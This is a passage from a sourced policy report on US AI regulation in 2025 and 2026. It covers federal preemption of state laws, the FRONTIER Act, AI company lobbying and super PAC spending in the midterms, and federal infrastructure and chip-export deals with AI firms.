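The FTC's theory is that consumers expect a model to give its most accurate answer, so a developer deceives them if a state law makes it change that answer. Federal law forbids such deception, so the company cannot obey both laws and the state law must give way. The claim of deception is doubtful, because a company could avoid deceiving users by telling them about the change. A policy statement also only explains how an agency reads a statute, and courts can disagree. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

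The White House has also stopped state legislation just by objecting to it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google sales manager, wrote a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and companies with popular chatbots to have plans to protect children. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters did not seem to hold the dispute against Fiefia, who beat a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

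Other states went ahead with their AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the next spring. In Minnesota, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the judge said the balance of interests favored the state "without hesitation".

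### The case for one national rule and the case for the states

Trump's order gives three reasons for overriding state laws. It says that fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws affect business far beyond the state's borders. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a rule made in California can affect people in Texas who had no vote on it.

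The argument about startups is stronger against some laws than others. California's AB 2013 affects small companies because it requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. But SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are also similar, so the extra cost of complying with all three is fairly low for now. It would rise if states began to require different tests or audits.

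The complaint about bias has a real basis. The most accurate model for predicting who will repay a loan may put some groups at a disadvantage, and a law against unequal outcomes may push a lender to use a less accurate one. However, the order claims only that Colorado's act "may even" force models to produce false results, and it gives no example.

The argument about state borders has had less success in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A state could probably defend an AI law in a similar way if it treats local and outside companies alike, though the Justice Department could try to show that the law burdens interstate commerce more than California's did.

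Supporters of state action mostly argue that Congress has not acted, and Quinlan reported that many state leaders give this as their reason for legislating. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has described state lawmakers as a "backstop" while Congress stalls. On this view, states should keep their laws until Congress passes one that is at least as protective. Many opponents of the moratorium would accept a national standard but did not want to give up state laws without getting anything in return.

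Republicans have continued to disagree about preempting state AI laws. Byron Donalds, then the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, said in mid-2026 that he disagreed with Trump on the issue, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

### From the White House recommendations to the FRONTIER Act

The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI and from penalizing developers when other people misuse their models. It also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. EPIC called the plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

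On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on reviewing new models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered states and safety advocates more in return for preemption. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper noted that the draft defined development broadly, as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and general laws, such as those on privacy, civil rights and product liability, would have remained in force.

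In exchange, federal law would have required a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would also have had to hire an "independent verification organization", a private firm licensed by CAISI, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the rules.

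Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI content (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. The practical result for a state would have been similar, since it could no longer strengthen its own frontier law while the ban lasted.

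The draft divided safety advocates. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that it was the best AI safety bill yet, partly because the verification firms would assess whether a company's safety plan was adequate as well as whether the company followed it. But he noted that the draft did not seem to require companies to act on the firms' advice and might preempt some child safety laws. The policy analyst Anton Leicht thought the trade worthwhile because it would start building the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and because waiting for a better bill could waste time. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state.

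A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption clause. They predicted that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labor groups also opposed the draft. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, while some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

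Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It kept the safety rules, made them stricter for the biggest companies, and preempted a smaller set of state laws. The table compares the draft with the bill, mainly as described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws preempted | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reports |
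| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Who must hire a verification firm | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years |
| Who licenses the firms | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Highest daily penalty | $1 million | $1 million per violation, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

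Below the top tier, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks.

The bill's most powerful new clause would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a weapon, a crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Companies could challenge an order at a hearing,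 where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. These powers go far beyond the voluntary arrangements the White House preferred, and also exceed those that SB 53 or the RAISE Act gives a state.

Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had criticized the draft, supported the revised bill, according to Capitol Releases. In a statement from ARI, Carson welcomed some of the changes but objected that preemption would begin at once while the system of private auditors would take years to build, that the wording might affect state laws protecting patients and consumers, and that the three-year limit had disappeared. The bill is also ambiguous about existing laws. It forbids states to impose "new" duties, which might seem to spare laws already passed, but the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and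 Illinois's SB 315 as its targets.

The sponsors argued that a national standard would keep developers accountable without a patchwork of state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said time was running out to get AI policy right (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the day the sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

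On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next House, Trahan published a summary of another revision, with the full text to follow. It proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only less protective state laws. This would answer Carson's complaint about a ceiling, but it would remove much of what companies wanted from preemption, because states could still add different requirements above the federal minimum. Someone would also have to decide which of two differently designed laws is more protective. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) before early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

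## Lobbying, donations and campaign money from AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Many of the companies that asked for preemption also spent heavily on lobbying, political donations and elections. Meta, the largest spender on registered lobbying, reported $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. AI investors and executives put far more into super PACs, and Anthropic funded rival groups that favor stronger regulation. Together these groups spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections but did poorly in the closest races.

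### Registered lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report each quarter how much they spent lobbying the federal government. The figure includes spending on their own staff and on outside firms. It covers every subject, so Meta's total includes its work on child safety and privacy as well as AI. The periods in the table differ, so the last column gives an average per quarter.

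| Company | Reported federal lobbying | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Amazon | Over $4 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 | Over $4 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 | $3.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $5 million in the first half of 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $2 million in the second | $1.8 million |
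| Nvidia | $4.9 million in 2025 and $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.2 million in the second | $1.1 million |

Meta spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and again in the third, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The AI developers spent less, but their spending grew much faster. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent nearly twice as much as a year earlier and Anthropic nearly three times as much, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic spent just $210,000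 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* in October 2026. It put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second and 61% more than a year earlier. A 23% rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own figures for that quarter total only about $4.4 million.

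Double counting may explain the difference. An outside lobbying firm reports what a client paid it, and the client includes the same payment in its own total, so adding the two reports counts the money twice. If POGO used the same method for every quarter, its growth rates could still be about right even if its totals are too high.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met White House officials and members of both houses of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amazon lobbied on data centers, the electricity grid and energy production in late 2025, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

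Companies from many other industries lobby on AI too. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025 (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million of AI-related lobbying that year. Some of the money came from opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which spent more than $1 million on lobbyists. Its members do not want developers to train on their music without paying.

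### What lobbying reports leave out

Lobbying reports do not break down a company's spending by subject. They list the chambers and agencies that lobbyists contacted, but usually not the officials, and they need not include what the lobbyists asked for. A company that lobbied on "AI safety standards" might have wanted stronger or weaker standards.

The law also defines lobbyists narrowly. Employees normally have to register only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time on lobbying over three months. Chief executives rarely spend that much, so their conversations with the president, including calls like those that preceded Trump's decision to cancel a signing in May 2026, usually go unreported. Grants to think tanks and most advertising do not count as lobbying. In October 2025 the AI industry was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign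 to promote federal rather than state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

### Gifts to Trump's inauguration, ballroom and super PAC

Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and Microsoft also contributed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money, his largest direct political contribution, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Earlier inaugural committees had often set their own limits on gifts. Trump's 2025 committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the previous record.

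Later in 2025, Trump began raising private money for a new White House ballroom. The donor list the White House released in October included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia then said it had contributed too. The list did not give amounts, but one is public through a legal settlement in which YouTube, which Google owns, agreed to put $22 million toward the ballroom to end Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) warned companies that Congress might examine their donations to the project.

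Larger gifts went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company that Altman co-founded, gave it $5 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million later that year. For the 2026 election cycle, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $42 million in gifts from AI industry sources to Trump and committees supporting him.

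*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants much stricter limits on political money, argued that the industry's early spending on Trump produced clear "returns" in policy. The argument fits the order of events, but Trump had already promised during the 2024 campaign, before any inauguration gifts, to repeal Biden's AI order. Some donors may also have wanted protection from Trump more than any particular AI policy. In a 2024 book, he threatened Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with life in prison if he interfered in that year's election.

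### The super PACs

By late September 2026, AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits ahead of the midterms, by Campaign Legal Center's count. Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofits usually do not have to. The table shows the main groups.

| Group | Main funders | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Raised $75.8 million by mid-2026; spent $28.4 million by mid-October |
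| Meta's committees | Meta | Elect state politicians who favor AI development | $65 million set aside; $1.6 million spent by March 6, 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safety rules | Spent $20.8 million by mid-2026 |

#### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. They copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics and reward allies in both parties. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes a lead committee that passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs the advertising campaign for federal rules. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation"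 or "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Figures for how much Leading the Future raised differ widely. Its lead committee told the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of that year alone, NOTUS reported. The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofits, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

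The network's spending is also partly hidden. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had concealed payments through shell companies. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, over $10 million in total that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The two corporations registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses.

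By the fall, the network had lost the support of some of its backers. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving.

#### Meta's committees

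Meta, which wants to prevent state AI laws, concentrated on state elections. It set aside $65 million for them, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its committees include Forge the Future, which supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats in Illinois. An anonymous tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), found that Meta's groups had spent $1.6 million by early March. Federal totals leave out much of this money, because candidates for state office file their reports with the states.

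#### Public First and other safety groups

Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, started Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First also has an arm for each party and a nonprofit called Public First Action. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given the nonprofit money on condition that it spend none of it on elections. Such a condition may have little effect, since the gift can cover other work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

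Safety groups may be no more open about their money than industry groups. Public First's three super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million by mid-2026 but spending $20.8 million. Much of the difference probably came through its nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized this secrecy but also found gaps in disclosure on the industry side. For example, the AI company Perplexity, which is barred from giving to federal campaigns because it is a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate company.

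Smaller safety groups joined the campaign spending in 2026. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Some of the safety movement's money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and Irwin, so some OpenAI employees and the company's president were funding opposite sides.

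Both sides often advertised on subjects other than AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI-funded groups with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC (both part of Public First), as well as campaign ads that never mentioned AI. Voters could not tell from such an ad that the candidate's position on AI was the reason for it.

### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest of the midterms was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Other estimates of the two sides' total spending range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Rogelberg 2026,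 in Fortune), perhaps because they include different groups or dates.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future had defeated its main target, which other politicians might take as a warning. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He rebuffed both companies in his victory speech and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the race was not a simple case of super PAC money producing results.

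It is also hard to say that money decided the race, because Bores's side spent almost twice as much and lost. Lasher had other advantages, including his past work as an aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Transformer reported that a government accountability group had raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and DREAM NYC, another super PAC that supported him.

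### The record in November 2026

Both networks had strong records before the general election. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in primaries, of whom 25 had won and two had not yet faced voters, according to a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

These win rates are a poor measure of the groups' power, because a super PAC can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The network could therefore advertise a 92% success rate even though about half of its money had backed losing candidates.

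Stan reported that Leading the Future also spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on races with little doubt about the winner. One recipient was Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill at odds with the network's founding aims. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Supporting likely winners does not change who sits in Congress, but it may earn a future lawmaker's goodwill.

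Among close general election races, the network put the most money into South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

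Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his House seat, and supported Pete Ricketts, who kept his Senate seat in Nebraska. It also spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who won his primary but lost the general election.

Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The network had reason to be pleased, but a Democratic landslide explains many of the results at least as well as AI does. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that less than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote.

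Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less after the PACs' election defeats. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What different companies want, and what they gain

No major AI company publicly opposes all rules. Andreessen Horowitz comes closest, arguing that laws should not regulate model development. The firm invests in many startups that would have to pay to comply with such laws, and it also owns a stake in OpenAI. Meta has a similar interest in avoiding rules on development, because a developer cannot easily control or recall an open model after releasing it.

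OpenAI, Google and Microsoft favor a single federal standard. This would save them the cost of following different state laws, and a light standard would also protect them from stricter ones. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and that Brockman donates in a personal capacity. The distinction is legally real, but not very informative when the company's president is one of the largest spenders on pro-industry campaigns.

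Anthropic also wants a national standard, but one with real safety duties, and it endorsed California's SB 53. It may benefit from such laws because it sells itself as a careful developer and already does much of what they require, so a new duty would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does not. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The free-market columnist Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that large companies do not need to capture AI rules because they are "the father of the regulations".

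The objection to Anthropic is plausible but weaker for the laws it has supported. SB 53's main duties apply to Anthropic but not to most startups. The company's founders also worried about dangerous AI before they had a business to protect. Anthropic can act from both self-interest and sincere belief, and both give it reason to support mostly the same policies.

Chip exports divide the industry differently. Nvidia wants to sell advanced chips to China, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that federal limits cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales. Anthropic wants tighter limits, which would serve the security goals it cites and also slow Chinese competitors. The two companies therefore lobby against each other on some of the most valuable decisions the government makes.

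### Does the money work?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of federal lobbying, found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. The study followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on, from 1999 to 2002. It drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials and compared each side's resources with the outcome. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

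Baumgartner and colleagues did not conclude that money is unimportant. Rich organizations often oppose each other, so their efforts can cancel out. Existing policy also reflects powerful groups' past victories, so those groups need only defend it. The study predates the 2010 court decisions that created super PACs, and its findings may apply less to choices a president can make alone.

The preemption fight fits these findings well. Four of the largest technology companies reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium, but it failed. Changing the law required agreement from many people, several of whom had their own reasons to refuse. Companies that oppose federal safety duties had an easier task, since Congress had never passed any. But their lobbying should not get credit for every year that Congress failed to act, because most bills fail anyway.

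Lobbying can be worth the money even when it rarely changes the outcome. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether energy policies became law, yet earned companies an average return of over 130% because the policies were worth so much. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, about 0.01% of the $50 billion in sales at stake, so even a tiny improvement in its chances could have covered the cost.

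Companies can also shape policy without winning a vote. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. Most of these methods leave little trace in disclosure reports. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office, and they show how experts thought influence worked but cannot measure how much it changed policy.

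When an official receives industry money and then does what the industry wants, at least three explanations are possible. The money may have changed the official's decision. It may have bought a meeting where the company made a persuasive argument. Or the official may have already agreed with the company, which gave money to help an ally.

There is good experimental evidence that donations buy access. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group described the attendees as donors to some offices, chosen at random, and only as constituents to the rest. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told the attendees were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

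Influence is harder to distinguish from shared belief. Hall and Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting and political advice. On this theory, lobbying makes an ally more effective without changing anyone's mind. According to the Brennan Center, Altman gave the legal maximum to Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium. The gift might have been a reward, an attempt to win future help, or support for someone whose views Altman liked.

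The same problem arises with officials such as Sacks, whose investments created a conflict of interest but who had also argued for light regulation on principle. Threats are even harder to detect, because when a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid an attack, no money is spent and there is no spending to record.

Better evidence of influence would show that an official changed course after a company intervened, while similar officials who had no such contact did not. Emails and meeting notes could provide some of it. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the Commerce Department made its chip export decisions and whether industry pressure played a role.

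## Federal projects that rely on AI companies: chips, data centers and public investment

The Trump administration needs AI companies for infrastructure as well as advice and campaign money. It wants new data centers, power plants, scientific computers and chip factories, and has asked private companies to pay for most of them. In return the companies have received faster permits, access to federal land and the president's public support. The exchange was most explicit in August 2025, when Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, and the Commerce Department let the sales go ahead.

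### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Trump announced Stargate, a project to build data centers for OpenAI, at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank stood beside him. Their companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion. The federal government put in no money, but Trump promised to use emergency powers to help the project get electricity.

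The announcement let Trump present an enormous investment as an early success, and gave OpenAI a presidential endorsement while it was still raising the money. Elon Musk, then working for Trump, said the partners did not have the money. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun under Biden. By September 2025 the partners had named five more sites and said they planned to invest over $400 billion within three years.

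The Genesis Mission is a government program that also relies on companies. In an executive order of November 24, 2025, Trump told the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science and to automate experiments. The order provided no new funding and gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

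In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It had already made a deal with AMD for two supercomputers in Tennessee. Under that deal, companies provide the machines and much of the capital, the government hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing power. The laboratories get new computers sooner than through a normal purchase, and the companies get a site with power and a chance to work with government scientists. Who profits from any discoveries will depend on the terms for patents and data, which the order left to the department.

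### Permits and electricity bills

The permitting order that Trump signed with the AI Action Plan in July 2025 covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. It directs agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review and to open federal land to them. The Energy Department offered sites in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee.

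These changes help only where a project needs federal approval. Most data centers are on private land, where local governments control zoning, and in November 2026 local voters backed many limits on data centers. State regulators set most household electricity rates. By early 2026, residents in many places feared that data centers would raise their electricity bills, and the administration needed to respond.

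Its answer was the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Trump announced in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4. According to the American Public Power Association and the trade publication MeriTalk, they promised to:

- build, bring or buy enough new power to meet their data centers' needs;
- pay for the grid upgrades that those data centers require;
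- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment even if they end up not using them.

The pledge has no penalties, and Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Michael Kratsios said that the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". That leaves enforcement to informal pressure from the president. Some supporters liked this approach, including Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, who said companies should be free to choose between building power plants, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates.

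Household bills could also rise even if a company kept its promise, because they depend on fuel prices, storms and old power lines as well as data centers. A technology company that pays for its own gas turbines may still push up the price of turbines for utilities. State regulators can make parts of the pledge binding by approving contracts that charge data centers separately, and these contracts probably protect households better than the pledge itself.

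The pledge gave the companies a national reply to local opposition, and David Sacks contrasted it with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban new data centers. It also gave Trump a response on electricity costs, which he had promised to lower but had not yet lowered, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech firms sign Trump pledge to have data centers pay* (2026). On July 23 he extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers, as the EPA (2026) announced. About 200 more utilities and developers joined, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers* (2026).

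### America.gov and cheap software for agencies

Federal agencies have also come to rely on AI companies' software. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents. These deals gave the companies a large customer that might find it hard to give up the tools when the price rose.

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find and use government services. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Americans might soon be able to use it to apply for a first passport entirely online. At the launch, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Later that day, he said AI executives had agreed to give more money to schools near their data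 centers or take steps to reduce energy costs.

A chatbot for public services could save people a lot of time. It could also make regulation more awkward, because an official who wanted to suspend an unsafe model would have to consider which government services ran on it.

### Nvidia's chips and the H20 deal

Nvidia sells most of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI. Its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, was just weak enough to sell there without a license under limits the Biden administration set in 2023. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it now needed a license, which stopped the sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

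Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his case to Trump in person. In July, shortly after one of their meetings, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. The Commerce Department issued them in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids the Commerce Department to charge a fee for considering a license application. The administration could argue that the companies had volunteered the money. The companies had little reason to sue, because they would rather keep 85% of the revenue than lose the sales. Anyone else would have struggled to show a court that the deal had harmed them.

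It also raised very little money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the first fight in Congress

Some members of Congress tried to limit the president's discretion over chip exports. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a major win for competitiveness and security, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia replied that its sales abroad did not leave American customers short.

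Negotiators dropped the measure in December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia's lobbying, and Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that the White House also opposed the measure. The case is better evidence of influence than most because the Senate had already adopted the measure. But Nvidia and the White House wanted the same result, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed.

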